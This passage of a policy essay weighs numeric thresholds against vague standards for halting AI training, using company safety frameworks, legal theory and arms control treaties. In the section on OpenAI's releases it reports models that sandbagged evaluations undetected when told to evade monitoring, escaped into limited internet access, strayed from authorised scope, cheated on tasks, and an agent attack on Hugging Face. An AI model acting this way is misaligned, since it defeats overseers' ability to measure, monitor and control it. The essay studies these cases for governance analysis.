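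Regulators who can't run a longer test can add a safety margin. To stop models with a true rate of 50% or more, they might halt training at a score of 40%. The model with a true rate of 55% would then score below that line only about once in 1,000 tests. But a model with a true rate of 45%, which the regulators meant to allow, would be stopped about 87% of the time. A margin also doesn't prevent a company from designing its models to score just below the threshold, because the company will aim for 39% instead.

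Using several tests can reduce both kinds of error, depending on how the rule combines them. Suppose there are three tests of 100 questions, each with a threshold of 50%, and luck on one doesn't affect the others. The table shows the outcomes for a model whose true score is 55% on all three, which should trigger a halt, and for one whose true score is 45%, which should not.

| Training stops if the model reaches 50% on | Chance that the 55% model escapes | Chance that the 45% model must stop |
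|---|---|---|
| The only test | 13% | 18% |
| Any one of three tests | 0.2% | 45% |
| At least two of three tests | 5% | 9% |

The two-out-of-three rule is clearly better than a single test at guarding against luck, but it is easier to game than a rule that halts on any of the three tests. A developer who wants its model to fail has to hold down only two scores instead of three. A regulator who trusts the developers should therefore prefer two out of three, and one who doesn't should halt on any of the three and accept that this will often stop a model that was under the line.

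## Who decides when the wording is vague, and how have they decided?

When a threshold is a phrase and the developer decides what it means, the developer can avoid crossing it by interpreting it narrowly, instead of trying to keep its score below a number. People have repeatedly applied such phrases to real models only under company safety frameworks, and most of the well-documented decisions are OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

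### How fast is too fast?

OpenAI must halt development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of self-improvement, which means "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is achieving a "generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months".

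OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, and it suggests such a step might come to take only four weeks. At that pace, OpenAI would complete about three generations before it had to stop if "several months" means three months, and six or seven if it means six.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the critique that proposed a two-month time horizon instead, argues that these terms are undefined and that OpenAI has no way to compare one release with another. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within a year. Someone who counts two generational steps between them will measure twice the pace of someone who counts one. The critique adds that even the best-measured trend, the rate at which pre-training methods improve, is uncertain by a factor of about three. People could therefore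 argue for months about whether a speed-up was fivefold or threefold.

The critique is right that the lagging indicator would stop development far too late. The leading indicator could stop it sooner, but only if OpenAI concludes that its own agent is superhuman.

The critique also objects to the clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The critique calls the clause an escape hatch, which is a little unfair given its conditions. But OpenAI judges whether it has met those conditions, and one of them, staying more protective than the rival, is easy to meet if the rival has hardly any safeguards. The clause could also shorten a halt, because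 OpenAI can restart sooner if a careless rival gives it grounds to lower the standard that its own safeguards must meet.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite the framework. The rewrite was not in force on 1 September, when the company still applied the 2025 definitions to Astra. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training safeguards as unfinished.

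In its 2024 and 2025 policies, Anthropic set its line at a twofold acceleration, meaning that the effective computation behind the world's best model grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. (Effective computation counts better methods as if they were extra computation.) Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the test required growth of roughly 1,000-fold in one year. This is more concrete than OpenAI's test because it specifies a quantity and a baseline. Anthropic would also count a projected increase, so it didn't have to wait for the year to end.

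In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached a twofold acceleration. Its other figures make that plausible. Even if the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research overall would be at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. By the same reasoning, Claude would have to lead 50% of the research to double the speed, and 80% to reach OpenAI's factor of five.

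However, this calculation assumes Claude only replaces work that people would have done anyway. If Anthropic also uses Claude to run thousands of experiments that nobody would have had time for, progress could double much sooner. Someone therefore has to estimate how much research would have happened without Claude.

### Acting before there is proof

OpenAI has several times treated a model as having reached a threshold before it had proof. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and treated it as "High" in biology. It turned on the safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first "High" model in cybersecurity, again as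 a precaution.

The most important of these decisions concerned Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after only a few days of results, it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

One way for a model to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra found two unknown flaws during that testing. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

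OpenAI read the vague word "many" cautiously. It did not object that these systems were too few to count as "many", as a company that wanted to carry on could have.

### When does a halt begin?

OpenAI was less strict about its duty to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet worked out what those would be. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development, and in practice the company stopped some of the work and continued the rest:

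| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
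| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI can defend this sequence. It did not determine that Astra was Critical until 1 September, and it announced the same day that the safeguards were good enough, so on this reading the duty to halt began and ended in the same post. But a company that decides for itself when it has crossed a line can put off that decision until it is ready to continue. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and its pauses set back research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays", partly because of an attack that its agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

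To release Astra, OpenAI also had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other safeguards to catch requests that Astra failed to refuse, but it had set no public figure for how many the model itself must refuse.

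Some of the evidence suggested that the safeguards were insufficient. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable. A more cautious company could have decided from the same results that the safeguards were insufficient, and the framework provides no way to determine which company was wrong.

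In all these early cases, OpenAI released the model. It launched ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex already labeled "High", and released Astra two days after calling it Critical. The framework may have worked as intended, since its purpose is to have safeguards ready in time. But applying a threshold early is much easier when it leads to extra safeguards than when it leads to an open-ended halt, so these decisions are weak evidence of how OpenAI would interpret a phrase that could stop its main business for a year.

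### The case for discretion

Defenders of vague wording have better evidence from what OpenAI did later in September. On the 20th, a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

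Neither decision depended on a model reaching a new level of capability. OpenAI's framework covers abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but a model can ignore its instructions without gaining a new ability in any of these. If OpenAI had been willing to stop only when a model passed another capability threshold, it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule.

The best argument for discretion is that nobody can list all the dangers beforehand, and a general phrase can cover one that nobody expected. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list in 2025 and made self-improvement a separate category. A sensible judge can also recognise a false alarm. A rule requiring a halt at 100% on ExploitBench would have relied on a score that OpenAI had good reason to distrust.

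SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that discretion may be pragmatic while so much is technically uncertain, but it scores most companies near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A company that asks for flexibility because it can't foresee every danger should at least commit to looking for new ones.

The argument is also a good reason to give someone discretion to stop development because of a danger nobody wrote down, but a much weaker reason to give a company discretion to continue past a limit it wrote down.

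### Two ways to retreat

OpenAI avoided one of its own requirements by interpreting it narrowly. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group claimed that OpenAI released the model without the protections it had promised for "High" cyber models against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

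OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the extra protections only if the hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods.

Both readings have some support. The framework contains the phrase "in conjunction with", but in the column that explains the risk. The next column, which lists what OpenAI must do, requires protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use and doesn't mention autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is stronger, because an exception to a company's duties would naturally appear in the list of those duties.

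OpenAI then concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts that the model lacked long-range autonomy, although it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. It skipped the protections for autonomy because the tests hadn't shown that the model was above the threshold. This reversed the burden of proof it had used for hacking, where it applied the threshold because it couldn't show that the model was below it.

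It also published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, too late for anyone outside to challenge it beforehand. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy, which METR had counted among the eight with conditions for halting development. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

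The argument for this change, which is a serious one, is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. But people could have made the same argument in 2023, when Anthropic first published its policy, and the company changed its mind when it had far more to lose from a pause.

More precise wording would not have prevented this, because Anthropic could have deleted a benchmark score as easily as a general promise. A score would, however, have let outsiders see how close the company was to having to stop. The February change is therefore stronger evidence against letting a company control the text than against vague wording. The new condition is also vague, because Anthropic decides whether its lead is "significant".

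A company can still pause without having promised to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By December it had nevertheless chosen to delay the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it decided this independently of any safety incident. The delay may well have been useful, but nobody could have predicted it from a written condition, or objected if Anthropic had shortened it.

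### Letting someone else decide

In all of these cases, the company that would have had to stop also judged whether it had to. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the process. The group tries to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes sense for everyday safeguards but is an odd aim for a group that may need to recommend a halt.

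Other companies have even fewer checks. SaferAI's reviewers found that seven of twelve companies gave internal auditors no role in their frameworks, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

Last November, OpenAI gave four outside firms, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

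In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Under this arrangement, if Apollo finds that the next model could secretly work against its developers, the public may read about it, but OpenAI will still decide whether training continues.

A government would have different interests from a company. A company keeps most of the profit from continuing development but bears little of the harm if its model helps someone attack a power grid, while a government has to answer to the people who lose electricity. Still, a government whose companies lead the field will be reluctant to stop them while another country catches up, and the other country has a reason to judge every borderline model dangerous.

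When a trigger's wording is vague, the voting rule matters as much as the wording. If the United States and China must both approve a run, as in MIRI's draft, a disagreement about the meaning of "worrisome" stops it. The run may go ahead despite that disagreement under a rule that lets runs continue unless a majority objects.

An independent institute would have less to gain from either answer, but it would depend on the company for access to the model and much of the information about it. It might also not know the answer, like the safety testers who reportedly couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. That uncertainty would have blocked the release if OpenAI had needed to prove to an outside judge that Astra was safe, but allowed it if a regulator had needed to prove that Astra was dangerous. Moving the decision out of the company therefore doesn't settle much unless the text also says who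 has the burden of proof.

OpenAI now accepts part of this burden. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In November it proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Someone would have to accept or reject each demonstration, but OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom.

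OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what a model does. It reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it, but still judged its safeguards sufficient. An outside judge applying the same rule to the same results might have found them insufficient.

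## What do law and arms control show about precise and open wording?

An old question in law is how much of a decision to settle in advance. A command is a rule if lawmakers fix its content before anyone acts, and a standard if a judge or official works out its content when applying it to what somebody did. "Do not drive faster than 50" is a rule, and "do not drive unreasonably fast" is a standard. Under the standard, a driver on an icy road has to guess what a judge would consider unreasonable.

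Kaplow's Duke Law Journal article *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the effort that precise rules and open standards require. Rules take more effort to write, because lawmakers have to find the right answer for cases that haven't happened yet. Standards take more effort to use, because everyone has to work out what the law requires and every court has to do it again. Lawmakers make the extra effort once, and it saves effort each time the rule is used, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation recurs often, as speeding does.

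Whether a law is a rule or a standard is a separate question from how detailed it is. A speed limit can be one number or a long table for different vehicles and weather, and it is a rule either way. OpenAI's sentence about novices is quite detailed, but it is still a standard because someone has to decide afterwards what counts as "meaningful" assistance.

### How often would anyone use a halt trigger?

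Suppose a halt rule takes 1,000 days of expert work to write and one day to apply to a model, while a phrase such as "substantially increase" takes 50 days to apply. The rule saves 49 days per use, so it saves time overall from the 21st use. Developers would have to check the trigger before every large training run, even if it only ever stopped development once. If ten companies checked four models each in a year, that would be 40 uses.

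The field changes quickly, which weakens the case for the rule. If officials revised it every two months, as Heim and Koessler have suggested for computation limits, each version would be used about seven times and save about 330 days of work. The rule would then be worthwhile only if each revision took less work than that.

However, drafting costs hardly matter when the stakes are this high. A thousand days of expert work might cost a million dollars, which is trivial compared with the harm from stopping a huge industry by mistake or failing to stop a disaster. Drafters should therefore care mostly about which wording leads to fewer serious errors, and Kaplow's argument about costs doesn't show which wording that is.

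Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. If a court decides only after training that a model was too dangerous, the decision comes too late. An official can apply a standard before training begins, as a licensing body does, but then every developer has to wait for a decision.

### Ten thousand tons

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the size of their warships. Cruisers were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The treaty defined tonnage as the weight of the ship with its crew, weapons and ammunition on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, so no navy could get under the limit by weighing an empty ship.

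The treaty's limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns was meant to hold down the size of cruisers, but most cruisers of the time were much smaller. After the treaty, all five navies normally built cruisers close to the limit, since a smaller ship would probably lose to a rival's full-sized one. The treaty also didn't limit how many cruisers a country could have, so the navies competed in numbers as well.

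Some ships then exceeded the limit, including Japan's Myōkō class and Italy's Zara class, the latter by more than 1,000 tons. Sometimes designers misjudged the weight, and sometimes they knew that the guns, armour and engines their navy wanted would make the ship too heavy. Other governments suspected this but couldn't weigh a foreign warship. In 1936, after more than four years in service, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to dock for repairs at Gibraltar, where the British reportedly worked out that she was over the limit.

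A later treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the total tonnage of cruisers with 8-inch guns and put those with guns of up to 6.1 inches in a separate category. Japan built its Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns and later replaced them with 8-inch ones. An inspector checking the ships when they were new would have found the permitted guns. Similarly, AI developers could train a model further after it passes its tests.

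Nvidia likewise scaled its export chips down to meet a limit. The cruisers show that a limit can also lead builders to scale up to it, at least when they are competing. A company that would have been content with a run of 10²³ FLOP may feel it has to use the full 10²⁴ that a treaty allows, because its rivals will.

### Measuring 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a limit that scientists could measure from another continent, and the parties still argued about it until 1990. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

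The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came from bargaining. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Word then came overnight that the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150. All three levels were easy to monitor, and 150 was most likely chosen because it would disrupt the American weapons programme least. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir by a member of the delegation, says the negotiators left the figure to the two leaders and expected something like 100, 200 or 300. Governments negotiating an AI limit would probably also begin by asking which of their own models it would affect.

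The treaty left almost two years before the limit took effect. Both countries could test new warheads during that time, and American tests reached two to seven times the limit. The director of an American weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had provided the data for the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles. An AI treaty with a start date two years away would give developers the same reason to train their largest models before the limit began.

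To check the limit, each country measured how strongly the other's explosions shook the ground and converted the reading into kilotons. The American formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the shock. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so a bomb of the same size produces a stronger signal there. American scientists had known of this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula estimated it at 300 kilotons.

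In 1977 an American review panel agreed that the Soviet readings needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested because it didn't want to miss a violation. Soviet tests near the limit therefore tended to appear above it, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* defends the suspicion that the Soviet Union cheated. It objects that within a year after the United States changed its estimates, the Soviet Union nearly doubled the yields of its tests and again appeared to exceed the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attribute the high estimates to geology and call the claims of cheating incorrect. They have the better case. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still measured above 150 kilotons, but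 van der Vink and Paine report that all were within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit. When seismologists used the same methods on American tests, about as many came out too high.

For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of the readings would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a country that set off 300 kilotons had less than one chance in 40 of a reading at or below 150, and the same chance of a reading above 600, so it couldn't count on a low reading.

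The head of the arms control agency went further in 1988. Asked why he considered violations likely, he replied that the United States could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying. His answer put the whole burden of proof on the Soviet Union, and the numerical limit of 150 kilotons did not prevent this.

Better data would have settled much of this. The treaty required each country to give the other the true yields of two tests at each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. American senators held up ratification partly because they didn't trust the measurements. The countries finally exchanged the data in June 1988.

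Later that year the Americans invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to watch them measure the yield of a test with a cable buried near the bomb, the method the Reagan administration preferred. The cable measurement was 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, but American officials announced that the test had clearly been under it. The Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismic instruments, which the Americans had called unreliable, had measured 140. The treaty was finally ratified in December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the success of these joint experiments.

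Van der Vink and Paine conclude that successive American governments exaggerated the measurement problem because they wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for an environmental group, and the article clearly favours a full test ban, but the pattern of events supports their conclusion. When a treaty limit is a number with an error range, a government that dislikes the treaty can keep raising technical objections for as long as it wants.

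The drafters foresaw that weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, under what people called the "whoops" clause. AI developers can't predict test scores exactly either, but unlike an explosion, a model that scores slightly too high still exists afterward.

Neither country can be shown to have cheated, so the limit more or less held. Yet the two countries carried out nearly 500 tests between 1976 and ratification. Missiles became more accurate and scientists got better at predicting large explosions from small ones, so large tests mattered less each year. Limits on training computation would similarly become less effective as methods improve.

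### What counts as a nuclear explosion?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaced the number with a total ban. Its first article forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty does not define an explosion (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

The negotiators knew about the gap. By 1994 all the participating states wanted a ban without a yield limit, according to Arnett's review of the talks for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. But they could not agree on hydronuclear experiments, which set off a nuclear device while releasing very little nuclear energy. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the United States wanted the five recognised nuclear powers to agree among themselves to allow tests with yields of up to 4 pounds (1.8 kg)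 of TNT, about one 80-millionth of 150 kilotons. China feared that it lacked the technology for such small tests and wanted to ban any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy".

In 1995 the United States, France and Britain all adopted a "true zero" position. President Clinton announced in October, with President Yeltsin beside him, that Russia supported it, though the Acronym Institute found Russia's position less clear. The negotiators left the definition out of the text and relied on this shared understanding.

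Thirty years later, experts still disagree about whether the five powers read the test ban treaty the same way. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) maintains that all five read it as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), thinks China and Russia may believe it allows small chain reactions if the explosion isn't too big.

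In 2019 the United States accused Russia of conducting nuclear tests with yields above zero. When a reporter pressed the American intelligence chief who had made the charge, he said only that Russia had the "capability" to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019). In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusations "outright lies".

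A test with a yield of hundreds of tons would break the treaty on almost any reading, so the dispute there is about whether one took place. For the smallest tests, the countries may disagree about both the facts and what the treaty means. TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges* reports that an American official is almost certain a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan was an explosion. The Arms Control Association considers the data inconclusive. Inspectors can't visit the site because nine states have not ratified the treaty and it has never entered into force.

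A limit of zero is clearer than a limit of 150 kilotons but harder to check. Instruments all over the world detect any nuclear explosion near 150 kilotons, leaving only its exact size uncertain, but they may miss a very small one. A ban on AI systems that can give *any* help with a weapon would also be hard to check, because the tests would have to detect an effect close to zero.

Unclear wording also gives each side a reason to adopt the loosest reading. The United States has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, which would mean following the standard it believes they have set for themselves. Developers who suspect their rivals of a loose reading of "substantially" could adopt the same reading.

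Still, the treaty supports the case for open wording. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before it, and the last full-scale test anywhere was North Korea's in 2017. The argument about tiny chain reactions has not made anyone doubt that a 10-kiloton blast is a nuclear explosion. A vague phrase can work if most of the cases that matter are obvious. "Substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons" has fewer obvious cases, because a model's usefulness grows gradually and there may be no single event that everyone recognises.

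### A clause about purpose and a list of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses both precise and open wording. Its definition of a chemical weapon is a standard. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide on an Indian government site, the definition covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, except those intended for permitted purposes in suitable types and quantities. Under this general-purpose clause, chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but counts as a weapon when put in a bomb.

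The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to the annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the lists identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Inspectors can therefore check factories against a list without guessing anyone's intentions, and a government can't defend a poison by pointing out that it isn't listed.

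The general-purpose clause has covered chemicals that were not on the lists. Chlorine is not listed because industry uses so much of it, yet international investigators could still treat it as a chemical weapon when they concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped it on the town of Saraqib in 2018. In March of that year, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, from a family that the member states did not agree to add to the lists until November 2019. The clause already covered the agent, whereas a definition based only on the lists would have left the attack outside the convention.

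The open clause covered Novichok immediately, but its exception for law enforcement has caused disputes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a powerful sedative into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether using such chemicals counted as law enforcement. Only in 2021 did the member states decide, by a vote, that spraying them did not.

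### When nobody knows where the danger lies

All of these treaties depend on countries holding back when each would gain from going a little further. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used a laboratory game to test whether people are better at holding back when they know exactly where disaster begins. They had dangerous climate change in mind, but the game was abstract.

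The participants played in groups of ten for real money. Each could buy tokens for a common pool, and everyone in the group lost much of their money if the pool was too small. Players could first propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but pledges were not binding. Some groups knew that they needed 150 tokens, while others knew only that the requirement was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely.

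In a simplified version, suppose a token costs €1 and each player loses €15 if the group falls short. If the group needs exactly 150 tokens and has 149, any player gains by spending €1 on the last one to avoid losing €15. The players only have to trust each other to do their share, which makes this a coordination game.

If the requirement could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more token reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who pays €1 for the token, so a selfish player won't buy it. But it is worth €1.50 to the ten players together, so the group would be better off if everyone kept buying. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each player does best by leaving the cost to others, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so.

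The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. The great majority of groups that knew the threshold reached it, and cooperation collapsed when its location was uncertain. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made little difference. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the location was. They predicted that groups would succeed when the range of possible locations was below a dividing line and fail when it was above, and behaviour changed sharply around that line. In the simplified game, the line is at a range of 15 tokens, where one more token is worth exactly the €1 it costs.

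The players in these experiments were uncertain about where the disaster lay, but the rules of the game were clear to all of them. They never had to interpret a vague agreement or argue about whether someone had kept to it, so the experiments don't prove that treaties need exact numbers.

Governments could agree on a precise limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without knowing whether danger begins at 10²³ or 10²⁷. Each would still be tempted to go slightly over, since a small excess would probably not cause the disaster. In laboratory experiments with an uncertain threshold, players can also agree on a precise target, but their contributions tend to fall short of their pledges. This suggests that governments won't keep to an agreed number just because it is precise if nobody is sure that danger begins there. Research that narrowed the range would help more than precise wording, and so would penalties for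 exceeding the limit.

The games were also more forgiving than AI development because players' contributions added up, so a generous player could make up for one who gave little. If a single developer trains a model that escapes human control, other developers' restraint doesn't help.

### What a kiloton has that a test score lacks

The dispute over 150 kilotons could end because an explosion has one true yield, even if nobody can measure it exactly. Van der Vink and Paine explain that three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 when combined, because their random errors partly cancel. Exchanging the true yields of a few past tests reduces the remaining error.

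A model's capability is different. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its cheating measure two separate quantities, so an average of them would mean nothing. More data would not show which one was right, because that depends on what someone decides the test is for.

A ship's tonnage also stays the same unless somebody rebuilds the ship, which takes months in a dockyard where people can see it, while a finished model can improve whenever someone gives it a better harness. Training computation is more like tonnage or the yield of a nuclear test, since an inspector can count it and it doesn't change afterwards. But seismometers in another country can't detect a large training run as they can a large nuclear test, so inspectors have to be let in or find the data centre by other means.

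The general-purpose clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention isn't easy to apply to AI either. A government that stores tonnes of nerve agent has no good peaceful explanation, so the type and quantity of a chemical are good evidence of its purpose. But the same general-purpose AI model may help both a medical student and a poisoner. A clause about purpose could outlaw the poisoner's use, but it would give no reason to stop training the model.

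Kaplow also assumes that a court will eventually settle what a standard means, making later cases easier to decide. Neither the naval powers nor the two countries that argued about 150 kilotons had such a court. The chemical treaty comes closest, because its members meet regularly and can vote on what the words cover.

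## Can a number and a judgement be combined in one trigger?

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors lists to check and lets governments judge everything else by its purpose. AI laws and proposals similarly combine numbers with judgement. A number may apply unless a developer successfully argues for an exemption, or it may only require a more demanding test. It can also describe the feared harm or its probability. Who makes the judgement, and what happens until they make it, mostly determine how well a combination resists gaming and self-serving interpretation.

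### A limit that developers can contest

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU), and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less computation, based on criteria listed in an annex, such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

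The power to designate matters because some strong models fall below a computation threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took less than a third of the computation set as the EU's threshold. MIRI's treaty would have banned that training run, but only because its limit is a tenth of the EU's. EU officials can instead keep a high threshold that covers few companies and designate individual models below it.

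The figure also determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose two models look equally risky and the evidence on both is unclear. If one took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the other 0.9 × 10²⁵, the first model's developer has to persuade the Commission that the extra duties should not apply, while the Commission has to show that they should apply to the second. A developer still has a reason to stay just under the line, but it gains less than it would under a purely numerical limit, because the Commission can designate its model anyway. Assigning the burden of proof is a good use for an imperfect number because that burden can matter more than the exact cut-off, as it did in the laboratory trial with novices.

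The act's definition of high-impact capabilities would work badly in a halt trigger. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a developer can argue that its own model no longer qualifies because others have moved so far ahead. This is reasonable when the aim is to give the leading companies extra duties. But if the definition decided who must stop, each company that broke the halt would strengthen the next one's argument that its model didn't qualify. A halt trigger should use a fixed comparison, such as the best models on the day the treaty was signed.

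A drafter who used this design would also have to decide whether training can continue while officials consider the developer's arguments. If it can, a developer can file a long submission and finish the run before officials have read it.

The code of practice that accompanies the act comes closer to requiring a halt. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the law. Its signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They normally determine this using risk tiers, which must be "measurable", and they must leave a safety margin.

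Companies can use different scales for "measurable" tiers, however. One could define a tier by a score of 60% on a virology test. Another could ask a panel of its own biologists whether the model is as useful as a colleague, and both could claim to have complied. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that there is no consensus on its meaning. The company therefore chooses the scale, the cut-off and what counts as acceptable, but the Commission's AI Office can object, which is more outside control than a company's own framework provides.

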